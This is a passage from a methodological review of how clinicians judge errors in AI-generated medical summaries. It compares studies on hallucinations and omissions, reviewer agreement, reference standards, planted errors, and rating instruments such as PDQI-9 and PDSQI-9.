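In the other case, the ambiguity was in the prompt, which instructed GPT-4o to "show temporary medication". The clinicians judged the summary against this instruction but interpreted it differently. The invented pneumonia patient, for example, went from a levofloxacin drip to tablets that she was still taking when she left hospital. One reviewer might take "temporary medication" to mean only the drip, another only the tablets, and a third both. Deschepper and colleagues found that such wording lowered agreement even where the model had made no mistake. They later held workshops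 to make the prompts unambiguous.

### How far a better rule can go

Savkov, Moramarco and colleagues (2022), in *Consultation Checklists*, tried to reduce disagreement by giving every reviewer the same list of facts. One clinician listened to each consultation and wrote down everything that came up, relevant or not. Three other clinicians then used the lists to check 20 machine-written notes. They had first completed two practice tasks and met to settle every disagreement.

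Agreement on the number of missing items was 0.97, compared with 0.37 for omissions in the earlier study by Moramarco and colleagues, whose reviewers had worked from the recordings. Agreement on incorrect statements was 0.73, compared with 0.54 in the earlier study. The two studies used different consultations and different numbers of reviewers, so the checklist may not be the only reason agreement was higher.

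With the checklist, reviewers also no longer had to decide whether a fact belonged in the note, only whether it was there. When they rated the importance of each item in the note, agreement was just 0.52, and it ranged from 0.39 to 0.70 depending on which two clinicians Savkov and colleagues compared. The checklist and training may have made coverage easier to judge, but the clinicians still disagreed about which items mattered.

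### When both reviewers have a point

Language researchers increasingly treat some disagreement as legitimate, and call it human label variation. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) distinguishes it from annotation error, which has an invalid cause such as carelessness, misread instructions or a software fault. The paper cites an analysis of two datasets in which people compared or rated AI answers. Annotators disagreed on more than 30% of the examples, and fewer than a quarter of those disagreements were due purely to error. Choosing between chatbot answers is more a matter of taste than judging the contents of a medical summary, so a smaller share of physicians' disagreements may well be legitimate.

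Moramarco and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement about omissions to style, since some of their general practitioners recorded everything and others only the most important facts. Relevance also depends on the reader. A general practitioner needs to know about the invented patient's lung nodule and repeat scan, while a nurse on the next night shift may find it more useful to know that the patient slept badly. If the instructions do not name a reader, two reviewers can have different readers in mind and reach different judgments that are both correct.

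It would be too convenient, however, to put every split down to legitimate differences. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 judgements by physicians on whether AI answers to health questions met particular criteria. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. For some of the questions, a separate group of physicians had recorded what kind of uncertainty was present:

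| Uncertainty in the question | Cases on which physicians disagreed |
|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
| Genuine medical ambiguity only | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous phrasing | 28.0% |

Physicians disagreed about twice as often when the question lacked information or was badly worded, which the people who write the questions could fix. They disagreed no more often when medicine itself had no clear answer. But these categories account for only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and Borgohain and Mariathas could not explain most of the rest. Some of it may be inconsistency within individual physicians, which Borgohain and Mariathas could not measure because no physician judged the same case twice.

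Evaluators should therefore rule out oversight and ambiguity before they call a split between reviewers legitimate. If the reviewers still disagree, evaluators can publish the split as it is. In the Stanford test, that would mean reporting 71 omissions that both clinicians confirmed and 70 that only one confirmed.

### Definitions in use

Even clear rules can differ between studies. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2025), reviewers checked GPT-4's summaries of 100 emergency visits and found hallucinations in 42% of the summaries, omissions in 47% and inaccuracies in 10%.

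The researchers called an error an inaccuracy if the summary contradicted correct information in the doctor's note, and a hallucination if the correct information was nowhere in the note. This test is workable, but it would not settle the vitamin D case, because the answer depends on what a drug's absence from the discharge list means. If it means that somebody stopped the drug, "unchanged" is an inaccuracy. If it means nothing, the correct status is not in the letter and "unchanged" is a hallucination.

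The 42% also depends heavily on two decisions about what to count as a hallucination. The software that removed identifying details from the notes also removed some clinical information. GPT-4 sometimes filled the gaps with guesses, which account for 15 of the 48 hallucinations the reviewers described. It also added follow-up advice and warnings about when to return to hospital. These were often appropriate for the patient, but they counted as hallucinations because the doctor had not written them down. Without these two kinds of error, the share of GPT-4 summaries with no errors rises from 33% to 47%.

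One argument for excluding the guesses is that a hospital using the tool on its own patients would not redact the notes. But the most dangerous hallucination in the study was one of these guesses. GPT-4 attributed a patient's symptoms to vertigo, probably from a stroke, when the diagnosis was migraine.

An omission was any information missing from the summary that the reviewer "deemed relevant". One reviewer marked a urine test positive for cocaine as an omission while commenting that it was "not extremely relevant", and another reviewer could easily have left it unmarked.

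Asgari and colleagues had no separate category for inaccuracies, so they counted a sentence that contradicted the transcript as a hallucination. Of the 191 hallucinations they found, 56 were negations of a clinically relevant fact. Williams and colleagues would probably have classified most of these as inaccuracies.

| | Williams and colleagues | Asgari and colleagues | Deschepper and colleagues |
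|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-4 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
| Source | One emergency doctor's note | Transcript of a primary care consultation | Synthetic discharge letter |
| What the rate counts | Summaries with at least one error | Sentences | Answers to questions about content |
| Hallucinations | 42% | 1.47% | 3.1% |
| Omissions | 47% | 3.45% | 15.6% |

Ranking these results would be a mistake, because most of the difference between them comes from the unit used to calculate each rate. The emergency summaries appear nearly 30 times as prone to hallucination as the primary care notes, although both studies used the June 2023 version of GPT-4. Per document, the averages are close. The 450 primary care notes contained 191 hallucinated sentences, or 0.42 per note, and the 100 emergency summaries contained 48 hallucinations, or 0.48 per summary.

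For omissions, the order is reversed. The 1,712 omitted sentences in the primary care study average 3.8 per note, while the emergency reviewers described 64 omissions, or 0.64 per summary. Even these averages are not directly comparable, because one missing fact can take up several sentences of a conversation but only a phrase in a doctor's note.

The prompt also affects the number of errors. Asgari and colleagues pooled 18 experiments, most of which varied the instructions or steps GPT-4 followed. One set of 25 notes contained 25 major hallucinations, and another set from the same consultations contained one. All the authors worked for Tortus AI, which was developing a product of this kind. They compared their best results with published error rates for human note-takers, but those rates came from a study with different reviewers and definitions, so the comparison has the same weakness.

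The Ghent reviewers could also mark a summary down for irrelevant details, which they did in 4.8% of their answers. The other two studies had no such category. If evaluators count omissions but not irrelevant details, a model can improve its score by leaving almost nothing out.

### Grading severity

Reviewers can always find something missing, so most evaluators also grade how much each error matters. Asgari and colleagues classed errors as "major" only if they could change diagnosis or management. By that definition, 44% of hallucinations were major, compared with 16.7% of omissions. They then gave major errors a risk level based on how often such an error occurred and how badly it could harm someone.

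Williams and colleagues found hallucinations to be the least serious type of error, whereas Asgari and colleagues found them more serious than omissions. In the Williams study, one senior emergency physician scored every GPT-4 error from 0 (no potential for harm) to 7 (potential for death). The average was 0.42 for hallucinations, 0.67 for omissions and 0.70 for inaccuracies. Different definitions may explain much of the disagreement between the studies. Williams and colleagues counted a good deal of sensible follow-up advice as hallucination but excluded direct contradictions of the source, which Asgari and colleagues considered the most worrying type.

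Some researchers have tried to automate the grading. MED-OMIT, a method published by Schumacher and colleagues in 2025, uses a language model to find facts from a doctor–patient conversation that are missing from the note. According to Lin and colleagues, the method then weights each fact by how much it affects a simulated differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain the patient's symptoms.

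This gives a consistent but narrow ranking. The hypothetical patient's lung nodule and apixaban dose would probably score low, because they do not help to explain her fever and cough. Both matter for what her doctors do next, so a rule that also covers management would score them higher.

### Written decision rules

An evaluation team can settle many of these cases by setting rules before the review begins. The rules below assume the reader is the next doctor to treat the patient, and a team evaluating summaries for other readers would need to adapt them. Reviewers should try the rules on a few practice summaries and discuss every disagreement, as the clinicians in Savkov and colleagues' study did.

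1. Accept an inference only if practically any clinician would draw it from the record alone. "Takes a blood thinner" is a fair description of a patient on apixaban. If the record leaves a cause, a diagnosis or a drug's status open, count a definite statement about it as a fabrication, even if it is probably right. For a drug that is on the admission list and missing from the discharge list, the faithful entry is "not stated at discharge". Tag these cases, so that the error rate can be given with and without them.

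2. Count a missing negative finding as an omission only if it rules out something the next doctor would otherwise have to consider. A normal blood test for heart damage belongs in the summary of a patient who came in with chest pain. In the other direction, count a negative statement as a fabrication if nothing in the record supports it. A record that never mentions allergies does not support "no known allergies".

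3. Check each statement against the latest entry on the subject. If the summary presents an old dose or an interim plan as current, mark an inaccuracy. Do not mark an omission when the summary leaves out a fact that a later entry replaced, unless the change itself matters, as when a doctor stopped a drug because it caused bleeding.

4. Decide whether there is an error before grading it. Call it major if a doctor who relied on the summary alone could make a different diagnosis or choose different treatment or follow-up, and write down the decision that would change. For the missing nodule, that decision is the repeat scan in three months. If two reviewers still disagree after reading each other's reasons, record both grades.

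## Choosing what the summary is checked against

Once a team has defined what counts as an error, it has to decide what reviewers will compare the summary with. The obvious choice is the patient's record, but a team can also use a physician's summary or a list of facts that a panel considers essential. Another option is to plant errors in summaries and see whether reviewers find them. The choice of reference can change the error rate, because a statement that is a fabrication according to one reference may be correct according to another.

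### The whole record

Williams, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries*, checked summaries against the record. They randomly selected 100 general medical stays at the University of California, San Francisco, and had GPT-4 Turbo write the narrative part of each discharge summary from the notes. Twenty-two attending physicians then compared these with the versions the hospital's physicians had already written, without being told which was which. The physicians' versions contained more abbreviations and redacted names, which may have revealed their source.

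Fourteen of the 22 reviewers were hospitalists, physicians who specialise in inpatient care, and only they looked for errors. They checked both versions against the full set of notes, so they counted errors in the physicians' summaries too.

| Average per summary | GPT-4 Turbo | Physician |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions | 1.75 | 0.86 |
| Inaccuracies | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| Hallucinations | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| All errors | 2.91 | 1.82 |

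GPT-4 Turbo made 60% more errors than physicians did, mostly because it left more out. The difference in hallucinations could be due to chance, but the other differences are unlikely to be. Without the physicians' column, a reader couldn't tell whether 2.91 errors is a lot.

The reviewers still rated the two versions about equally for overall quality (3.67 and 3.77 out of 5). They also scored potential harm from 0 to 7. On average, errors by GPT-4 Turbo and by physicians received almost the same score, but the model's summaries as a whole scored 0.84 and the physicians' 0.36, perhaps because the model's errors added up. Eleven errors had the potential to cause permanent harm or worse, and ten of these were omissions, five by the model and five by physicians.

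Two hospitalists independently reviewed each case. All the reviewers had first practised classifying errors on two other hospital stays, after which eight of them met the study's criteria for retraining. A third person then merged the two lists of errors for each summary, combining duplicates and averaging their harm scores.

Merging keeps every error that either reviewer named. The main results count the errors in the merged lists without showing how many both reviewers found, so a single reviewer could have averaged anywhere from about 1.5 to 2.9 errors per GPT-4 Turbo summary. The overlap between two reviewers can be small. When Lin and colleagues had clinicians check omissions proposed by a system built on GPT-5-mini, at least one clinician confirmed 83 of them, but both confirmed only 17.

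Merging the reviewers' lists also takes judgement. Suppose one reviewer wrote that the summary of the invented pneumonia patient omitted her lung nodule, and the other wrote that it omitted her repeat scan. The person merging the lists would have to decide whether to count one error or two.

### Unsupported and false

The reviewers judged that physicians hallucinated about as often as GPT-4 Turbo. A physician writing a discharge summary has usually met the patient and talked to colleagues, and may include something that nobody wrote down. The reviewers could not have confirmed such a statement because they had only the notes. Those notes also excluded any about the discharge itself, so an appointment made on the last day could easily have been missing. Williams, Subramanian and colleagues suggest unrecorded information as one possible explanation for the physicians' hallucination rate, but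 they can't rule out that the physicians got things wrong.

Physicians draw on more than the notes from the stay when they write a discharge summary. In *Is artificial intelligence capable of generating hospital discharge summaries from inpatient records?*, Ando, Okumura and colleagues (2022) traced 772 fragments of text from 24 discharge summaries at five Japanese hospitals to their sources. They found that 39% of the fragments came from outside the inpatient notes, and that 87% of the summaries contained at least one such fragment. Most of this material had a written source elsewhere, usually the patient's earlier records or a referral letter. About 4% of all fragments, including plans for after discharge and the physician's own reasoning, seemed to come from no document.

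The share from outside the notes ranged from 23% at one hospital to 60% at another, a gap that Ando and colleagues attribute to differences between record systems. The number of "unsupported" statements in a summary therefore depends partly on which documents the evaluators collect.

Whether the record supports a statement and whether the statement is true are separate questions. The invented patient can illustrate all four combinations:

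| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| In the record | She had pneumonia | She is allergic to penicillin (a clerk once copied this from another patient's chart) |
| Not in the record | She has a cardiology appointment, which her physician arranged by phone | She has a cardiology appointment, which nobody arranged |

Reviewers who have only the record can tell whether it supports a statement, but not whether the statement is true. This matters little when they judge a model's unsupported statements. The model had no source except the notes, so if it invented an appointment, "fabrication" is a fair label even if the appointment happened to exist. The same label may be unfair to a physician, who may know about the appointment from a phone call that isn't in the record.

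A comparison of fabrication rates based on the record is therefore biased against physicians, by an amount nobody has measured. The San Francisco figures are poor evidence that GPT-4 Turbo invented things no more often than physicians did. In a study of current patients, evaluators could reduce this bias by asking the physician where each unsupported statement came from.

A summary that repeats the false allergy is faithful to the record but wrong, and a reviewer would pass it. Real records contain misdiagnoses and outdated text that doctors have copied from note to note. When a later note corrects the mistake but the old version remains in the file, a rule to follow the latest entry is enough, but no rule about reading the record will catch a mistake that nobody has noticed.

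### One statement at a time

A reviewer who reads a whole summary can easily skim over a sentence. To prevent this, some researchers split the summary into statements and ask for a verdict on each. Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025) did this on the largest scale in *VeriFact*, where they needed human verdicts to test an automatic fact-checker.

The study used the records of 100 patients who had been in intensive care at a Boston hospital. Each patient's stay had two accounts, one by a physician and one by Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta. The study split every account into sentences and, separately, into single-fact claims, producing 13,290 statements.

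Twenty-five clinicians took part, and three of them judged each statement against the notes. They labelled it "supported", "not supported" (contradicted or only partly right) or "not addressed" (absent from the notes). For example, Llama wrote in one account that a patient "was intubated due to worsening septic shock", but according to the nursing notes, he was intubated for a procedure.

The average agreement between two clinicians was as follows:

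| | Single claims | Whole sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Llama's accounts | 88.5% | 84.7% |
| Physicians' accounts | 73.3% | 66.6% |

The physicians' accounts were harder to judge partly because the physicians knew things the reviewers could not look up. The files lack notes from ordinary wards, the emergency department and outpatient clinics, according to the documentation for a later release of the data, *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026).

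Most of the 88.5% is agreement that nothing was wrong, as with negligence in the Harvard study. Among statements that at least one clinician called "not supported", agreement was only 31% to 34%. A two-to-one split counts as one-third agreement, so unanimous verdicts of "not supported" must have been rare. Since 478 statements drew three different verdicts, the figures imply that all three clinicians chose "not supported" for only about 7% of the statements that any of them had labeled that way.

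Agreement of 7% is very low for a task that seems to require only looking things up, even though selecting statements that someone objected to is bound to lower it. Some of the disagreement comes from having two negative labels, because a clinician who thinks a statement is partly right and one who thinks the notes never mention it will choose different ones. Chung and colleagues also note that clinicians may differ in how they search, how they interpret what they find and how much support they require.

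Splitting sentences into single claims helped, because a sentence can be right about one thing and wrong about another. But splitting can also introduce errors. Llama wrote that a patient's tests, including a chest X-ray, CT scans and an ultrasound of the heart, showed no heart or lung emergency and no infection around the eyes. One extracted claim was that the heart ultrasound showed no infection around the eyes, which is nonsense and not really what Llama had written.

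The clinicians also could not identify omissions, because they never saw the account that the statements came from. Chung's team settled the final label for each statement by majority vote, with further clinicians deciding where all three had disagreed, so the reference is a record as the average clinician reads it.

### How long reviewers have to read

The clinicians in Chung's study spent 1,618 hours on their verdicts. Each clinician covered 12 patients and averaged more than five hours per patient, although that time included two accounts, each of which the researchers had split in two ways. Few evaluators can spend that long, so most limit the reading.

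Williams, Subramanian and colleagues chose stays of three to six days, partly to reduce their reviewers' workload, and excluded any with more than 31,000 tokens of notes because of a limit on the model they had first planned to use. Even 31,000 tokens is about 23,000 words, which would take well over an hour to read. Their results may not hold for longer stays, where there is more to summarise and more for a reviewer to miss.

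In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025) limited how long doctors could spend reading each patient's record. At NYU Langone Health in New York, junior doctors had ten minutes to read the record and three minutes to improve each summary. Some summaries came from a tool built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the others from the patients' own physicians. Eight hospitalists then compared the edited versions, also after ten minutes with the record.

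The hospitalists saw no difference in confabulations in 129 of their 200 comparisons. They thought the physician's version had fewer in 52 and the model's version had fewer in 19. Subramanian and Rosner (2025), in *Advancing Toward Clinical Deployment of AI-Generated Discharge Summaries*, point out that ten minutes with an unfamiliar patient's record may have been too short for the junior doctors to detect subtle errors. The same could be true of the hospitalists, so some of the 129 ties could be pairs with differences they didn't have time to find.

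A time limit for reviewers is reasonable if a hospital wants to know what a busy doctor will notice before signing, but not if it wants to know how many errors the summary contains. Evaluators should at least report how long reviewers had, and ideally how long they took.

The New York team also did not measure how well reviewers agreed about confabulations when it tested its quality standard on 24 summaries, because it expected too few confabulations to make this worthwhile. Any rare error presents the same practical difficulty. As a result, readers cannot tell how much to trust the verdicts on confabulations, which may be the error they worry about most.

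### A physician's summary as the standard

Comparing a model's summary with a physician's is much quicker than reading the record, but it works well only if the physician's summary is complete and correct, and reviewers find many errors in physicians' summaries. Those in San Francisco averaged 1.82 errors each. In a study by Shemtob and colleagues, clinicians commenting on summaries of simulated primary care records noted 12 inaccuracies in those written by clinicians and 11 in those written by GPT-4. In New York, the junior doctors changed an average of 45% of the text in physicians' summaries and 32% in the model's to meet the hospital's standard.

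In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, the Dutch study of 292 pairs of summaries, both reviewers trusted the physician's version in 95.5% of cases and the model's in 85.3%. But a reviewer can trust a summary that omits something, so this does not show that the physicians' versions would be adequate as an answer key.

Suppose the pneumonia patient's physician forgot about the nodule but mentioned the cardiology appointment, which she had arranged by phone. A reviewer who checked the model's summary only against hers would mark it down for leaving out the appointment, even though the appointment wasn't in the notes the model was given. If the model's summary included the nodule, the reviewer might call the nodule a fabrication. Ando's results suggest the first problem would be common, since 39% of what the Japanese physicians wrote would count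 against a model that had only the inpatient notes.

Scores such as ROUGE and BLEU have the same weakness when they compare the model's summary with the physician's. In the San Francisco study, such scores correlated only weakly with the reviewers' ratings. Scoring the physician's summary against the same notes as the model's is more useful than treating it as the standard.

### A list of key facts

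A panel can also read the record once, agree on a list of what a good summary must contain and give it to every reviewer. In *A pilot feasibility study comparing large language models in extracting key information*, physicians highlighted the key events in the records of intensive care patients, and the researchers checked how many of these appeared in summaries by GPT-4, ChatGPT and Llama 2. No model included more than 40% of the events.

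The 40% measures how far the models shared the specialists' view of what mattered. It may reflect a serious failure, but intensive care patients undergo many procedures, and a specialist may consider an event important even if the next doctor doesn't need to know about it. The same summaries would probably have scored lower against a longer list and higher against a shorter one.

A list makes reviewers more consistent because it settles what is relevant before they begin, as Savkov and colleagues' checklists did. The panel members who write the list may still disagree about what belongs on it, but this is easy to overlook because the published list shows only what they agreed on. Evaluators could publish how many panel members wanted each item, then report a model's omissions separately for items that everyone considered essential and items that only a majority did.

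Who sits on the panel also matters. In San Francisco, the reviewers included three primary care physicians and five physicians from skilled nursing facilities, which take patients who are not ready to go home. These physicians receive discharge summaries, but they gave only overall scores. The omission counts all come from hospitalists, who write discharge summaries. Primary care physicians might have noticed different omissions, so an evaluator who wants to know whether a summary serves its readers should include some of those readers on the panel.

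A list of what the summary should include is little help in catching fabrications. A summary can contain every item on the list and also include a false appointment, so the reviewer would still have to check the rest of the summary against the record.

### Planted errors

All these references require someone to judge the right answer. Evaluators can avoid this by inserting errors into correct summaries. If they change an apixaban dose from 5 mg to 2.5 mg, they know the error and its location, so they can measure a reviewer's sensitivity. Studies of chart review have rarely had such a direct test of whether reviewers are right.

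Researchers outside medicine have planted errors in summaries mainly to train and test automatic checkers, and have found that some of these edits don't make the summary wrong. *Falsesum* (2022) used a language model to turn correct summaries into false ones, then checked 200 of the results by hand. Of the summaries meant to misreport something in the source, 14% were still consistent with it, as were 19% of those meant to contain invented information. Evaluators who plant errors automatically should therefore have a person check each one.

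A planted error can also be detectable from the summary alone. A simple program given only the summaries correctly labeled them true or false 56% of the time in the *Falsesum* collection and 70% of the time in another collection, DocNLI. Always giving the more common answer would have been right 50% and 54% of the time. A reviewer might likewise spot a planted error because the sentence reads oddly, which would be weak evidence of how well they check a summary against a record.

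A bigger problem is that planted errors differ from the ones models make. *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization* (2021) compared the two in news summaries and found that the mix of error types differed, and that automatic checkers trained on artificial errors did poorly on real ones. The summarisers in that study are long out of date, but there is no reason to think that newer models' errors are easier to imitate. GPT-4's claim that a doctor had raised the dose of a diabetes drug "due to worsening control" was plausible, fluent and mostly true, whereas someone asked to invent an error would more likely change the dose.

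If planted errors are easier to find than natural ones, reviewers will seem better at catching errors than they are. Evaluators can make the test more realistic by planting errors similar to those that earlier reviewers confirmed in real AI summaries. They can also vary the difficulty, from a wrong dose to a wrong reason for a correct dose.

Omissions are harder to plant, because deleting a sentence from a summary creates an omission only if the sentence mattered. Deleting the nodule would be a fair test, since hardly any physician would defend leaving it out, but deleting a stable chronic condition might not be.

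Planted errors are also a poor test of specificity unless the rest of the summary is known to be correct. An AI summary may contain other errors, and if a reviewer flags one, a scorer with only the list of planted errors will count it as a false alarm. Someone then has to check the record to find out whether the reviewer was right.

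## Choosing a rating instrument

Reviewers can record their verdicts on an overall scale or by marking errors. On an overall scale, they score the whole summary for qualities such as accuracy and organisation. With error marking, they list each omission, fabrication and inaccuracy, often with a grade for severity. Overall scales are popular partly because there is published evidence that reviewers can use several of them reliably. However, most of that evidence is about the general quality of a document, and faithfulness is only a small part of general quality.

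The best-known scales descend from the Physician Documentation Quality Instrument (PDQI), a 22-item form from 2008 for judging physicians' notes in electronic records. *Assessing Electronic Note Quality Using the Physician Documentation Quality Instrument (PDQI-9)* (Stetson, Bakken and colleagues, 2012) reduced it to nine items. Reviewers score a note from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("extremely") on each item: up-to-date, accurate, thorough, useful, organized, comprehensible, succinct, synthesized and internally consistent. "Synthesized" means that the note reflects an understanding of the patient's condition and of what to do about it. Total scores range from 9 to 45.

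Only two of the nine items, "thorough" and "accurate", bear directly on faithfulness. An omission should lower the score for "thorough". Either a fabrication or an inaccuracy should lower the score for "accurate", so readers can't tell from that score which of the two the reviewer found.

Stetson and colleagues tested the PDQI-9 by having 31 physicians score three admission notes, three progress notes and three discharge summaries. The physicians agreed well, with an ICC of 0.83. To test validity, the researchers compared the totals with a single score for each physician's general impression of the note. This is a reasonable test of whether the form captures what physicians think of a note, but it doesn't measure how many errors they would catch.

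### Consistent reviewers who disagree with each other

The PDQI-9 did much worse in an emergency department in Melbourne. In *The 9-Item Physician Documentation Quality Instrument (PDQI-9) score is not useful*, Walker, Wang and colleagues (2017) wanted to know whether notes drafted by scribes (assistants who write during the consultation) were as good as other notes. They collected 220 notes, half of them by scribes, and had an emergency physician and either a senior nurse or a senior resident score each one.

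The correlation between the two reviewers' totals was 0.07, which is indistinguishable from zero. One note received 18 points from one reviewer and 41 from the other. The researchers also picked four notes as examples of good and poor quality and gave them to all nine reviewers. The reviewers' scores did not separate the good notes from the poor ones.

Yet the form's internal consistency was 0.93, which is very high. Internal consistency is the degree to which the items on a form rise and fall together. Researchers usually measure it with Cronbach's alpha:

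α = k / (k − 1) × (1 − Σσᵢ² / σₜ²)

Here k is the number of items, σᵢ² is the variance of the scores on item i, and σₜ² is the variance of the total scores. When scores on the items rise and fall together, the variance of the totals is much larger than the sum of the item variances, and α approaches 1.

An invented example shows how this can happen while the reviewers disagree. Two reviewers score four notes, and each gives a note the same score on all nine items:

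| | Reviewer A, every item | Reviewer A, total | Reviewer B, every item | Reviewer B, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note 1 | 5 | 45 | 5 | 45 |
| Note 2 | 5 | 45 | 3 | 27 |
| Note 3 | 3 | 27 | 5 | 45 |
| Note 4 | 3 | 27 | 3 | 27 |

Cronbach's alpha is exactly 1, because a reviewer's score on one item determines their scores on the other eight. The correlation between the reviewers is exactly 0, because A's score for a note doesn't help predict B's. Alpha measures only whether the items agree with each other, so it can be high even when the reviewers disagree.

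A very high alpha is even a slight warning for anyone interested in faithfulness. It may mean that reviewers form one impression of a note and write it down nine times, in which case the score for "accurate" is mostly a score for how good the note seemed. (Good notes may also really be good in most respects, so the figure alone doesn't prove this.)

The Melbourne reviewers may have agreed so much less than Stetson's because they had no training in the form and spent two to four minutes on each note, compared with seven to ten when Stetson's team developed it. Another possible reason is that the notes were very similar in quality, with an average total of 37.8 out of 45, so there were few differences for the reviewers to agree on. Walker and colleagues accept that training might help, but they advise against using the current form for emergency notes.

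### Scoring accuracy without the source

The Melbourne reviewers saw only the notes. One objected that it was impossible to judge the accuracy of a note about a consultation they had not attended, and gave every note a 4 for accuracy. The others also scored accuracy, though they had no better way to check it.

A newer German form has the same limitation. *Quality Assessment of Physician Discharge Summaries* (Bentheim, Fehring and colleagues, 2026) condensed 43 criteria that matter to recipients of discharge summaries into 12 items, and dropped criteria that a reviewer could not easily judge from the summary alone. Five physicians then scored 20 summaries without seeing the underlying records. They could notice a missing medication list, but would usually have missed a wrong dose or an invented appointment.

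Giving reviewers the source helps, but a score out of five can still be hard to interpret. *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation* (Weiner, Flanagan and colleagues, 2024) compared clinicians' notes on 49 primary care visits at the US Department of Veterans Affairs with transcripts of those visits. Nearly half of the notes referred to information or observations that the reviewers could not find in the transcript, yet the average score for "accurate" was 4.0 out of 5. "Thorough" averaged 3.7, although only 31% of the notes fully covered the medical issues that patients had raised.

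Some of those statements may have been true, but a reader who saw only the 4.0 probably wouldn't guess that they appeared in nearly half of the notes.

### An instrument built for AI summaries

*Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument*, the most careful attempt to adapt the PDQI-9 to AI, introduced a form called the PDSQI-9. In *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025), the developers describe settling its content through a semi-Delphi process. This is a looser version of the Delphi method, in which experts comment on successive drafts until they largely agree. The form has nine attributes:

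| Attribute | What the reviewer judges |
|---|---|
| Cited | Whether statements carry references to the right source notes |
| Accurate | Whether the statements are true to the notes |
| Thorough | Whether anything pertinent is missing |
| Useful | Whether the content is relevant to the clinician who will read it |
| Organized | Whether the order and grouping make sense |
| Comprehensible | Whether the wording is clear |
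| Succinct | Whether the summary is brief and free of repetition |
| Synthesized | Whether it connects the facts into an account of the patient |
| Stigmatizing | Whether it uses language that stigmatizes the patient |

Seven of these come from the PDQI-9. Citations and stigmatizing language replace "up-to-date" and "internally consistent". The form also describes the individual scores in writing, which gives reviewers more guidance than the labels "not at all" and "extremely". These descriptions tie "Accurate" to fabrications and misplaced facts, and "Thorough" to the number of pertinent omissions.

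Seven physicians tested the form on summaries that GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Llama 3-8B wrote from real patients' notes. They completed 779 ratings, which took about ten minutes each and roughly 130 hours in total. Those ratings cover only about 117 summaries, because almost every physician rated almost every summary.

The developers report agreement as an ICC and as Krippendorff's alpha. Krippendorff's alpha, which is unrelated to Cronbach's, resembles κ but works for scores and for any number of reviewers.

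| | ICC | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.791 | 0.394 |
| Thorough | 0.793 | 0.421 |
| Whole instrument | 0.867 | 0.575 |

The second column is lower largely because it describes agreement between individual physicians, while the first describes the reliability of the panel's pooled scores. By either measure, the physicians agreed less about accuracy and thoroughness than the 0.867 for the whole instrument suggests, so that figure is not a sound basis for choosing the PDSQI-9 to measure fabrications and omissions.

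Even the figures for the separate attributes may be higher than a hospital would get. The developers instructed the models to put errors into some of the summaries. This was sensible, because testing whether a form separates good summaries from bad ones requires some of each. But it also raises the ICC by enlarging the real differences between the summaries.

Suppose real differences between the summaries contribute a variance of 0.5 and the reviewers' inconsistencies contribute another 0.5. The ICC is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.50. If the evaluators add some very bad summaries, the real differences might contribute 2.0. The ICC then rises to 2.0 / (2.0 + 0.5) = 0.80, even though the reviewers are as inconsistent as before.

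The opposite happens when all the documents are about equally good. The German physicians gave nearly every discharge summary high marks for language and clarity, and Krippendorff's alpha for that part of the form was 0.02, although a statistic less sensitive to lopsided scores was 0.88. A hospital choosing between two good current models would see a similarly narrow range of quality, so it should measure agreement on its own summaries rather than assume the published figure applies.

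Longer records are another reason for caution, because the physicians' scores for "Thorough" diverged more as the source notes grew longer. This is probably because physicians have more to judge in a longer record and can more easily miss something.

The PDSQI-9 is already in use elsewhere. *Artificial Intelligence-Generated Electronic Medical Record Summarization in Breast Surgical Oncology* describes a breast surgery team that used a modified version to rate AI summaries of outside records. *LLM Judges Align with Clinicians on Clinical Summaries* describes an AI judge that applies the PDSQI-9.

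### The New York standard

The NYU Langone study, in which junior doctors edited hospital summaries before hospitalists compared them, used a shorter form. Its "4Cs" standard requires a summary to be complete, concise, cohesive and confabulation-free. Eight physicians wrote the standard. Colleagues outside the group then thought aloud while applying it so the team could find unclear wording.

Three attending physicians tried the instrument on 24 summaries, answering yes or no for each quality. For the average of the three physicians' ratings, Small and colleagues report ICCs of 0.83 for both completeness and conciseness and 0.76 for cohesiveness. They report no ICC for confabulations, which they expected to be rare.

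Agreement was much weaker in the main survey. Eight hospitalists who were new to the standard compared pairs of summaries, rating each quality on a five-point scale from "A is significantly better" to "B is significantly better". Two hospitalists gave exactly the same answer in 26% to 47% of cases, depending on the quality, and were within one step of each other in 63% to 88%. Random answers would match exactly 20% of the time and be within one step 52% of the time.

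The published counts also allow a rough check on confabulations, the quality that the team left out of its first test. Ties made up 64.5% of the answers about confabulations, and given how the answers were distributed, two hospitalists would agree exactly about 47% of the time by chance. The highest exact agreement observed for any of the four qualities was also 47%, so agreement about confabulations was at best barely better than chance. This estimate is imprecise because there were only 100 pairs, but it gives little reason to trust any one hospitalist's verdict.

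Small's team also added the four results into a composite, on which the model's edited summaries scored 1.70 points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The components were more informative, with the model's summaries scoring 3.00 points higher on completeness and 0.98 lower on freedom from confabulations, both statistically significant differences. In the composite, extra completeness offset extra confabulations, which many physicians would not accept.

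### High totals and serious errors

The same thing happens within a single summary. Suppose the AI summary of the invented pneumonia patient was faultless except that it halved her dose of apixaban. A reviewer who spotted the mistake might give it 2 for "accurate" on the PDQI-9 and 5 for everything else, a total of 42 out of 45. A perfectly faithful summary that was a little disorganized, wordy and hard to follow might get 4 on three items and also total 42, although only the dose error could lead to a stroke.

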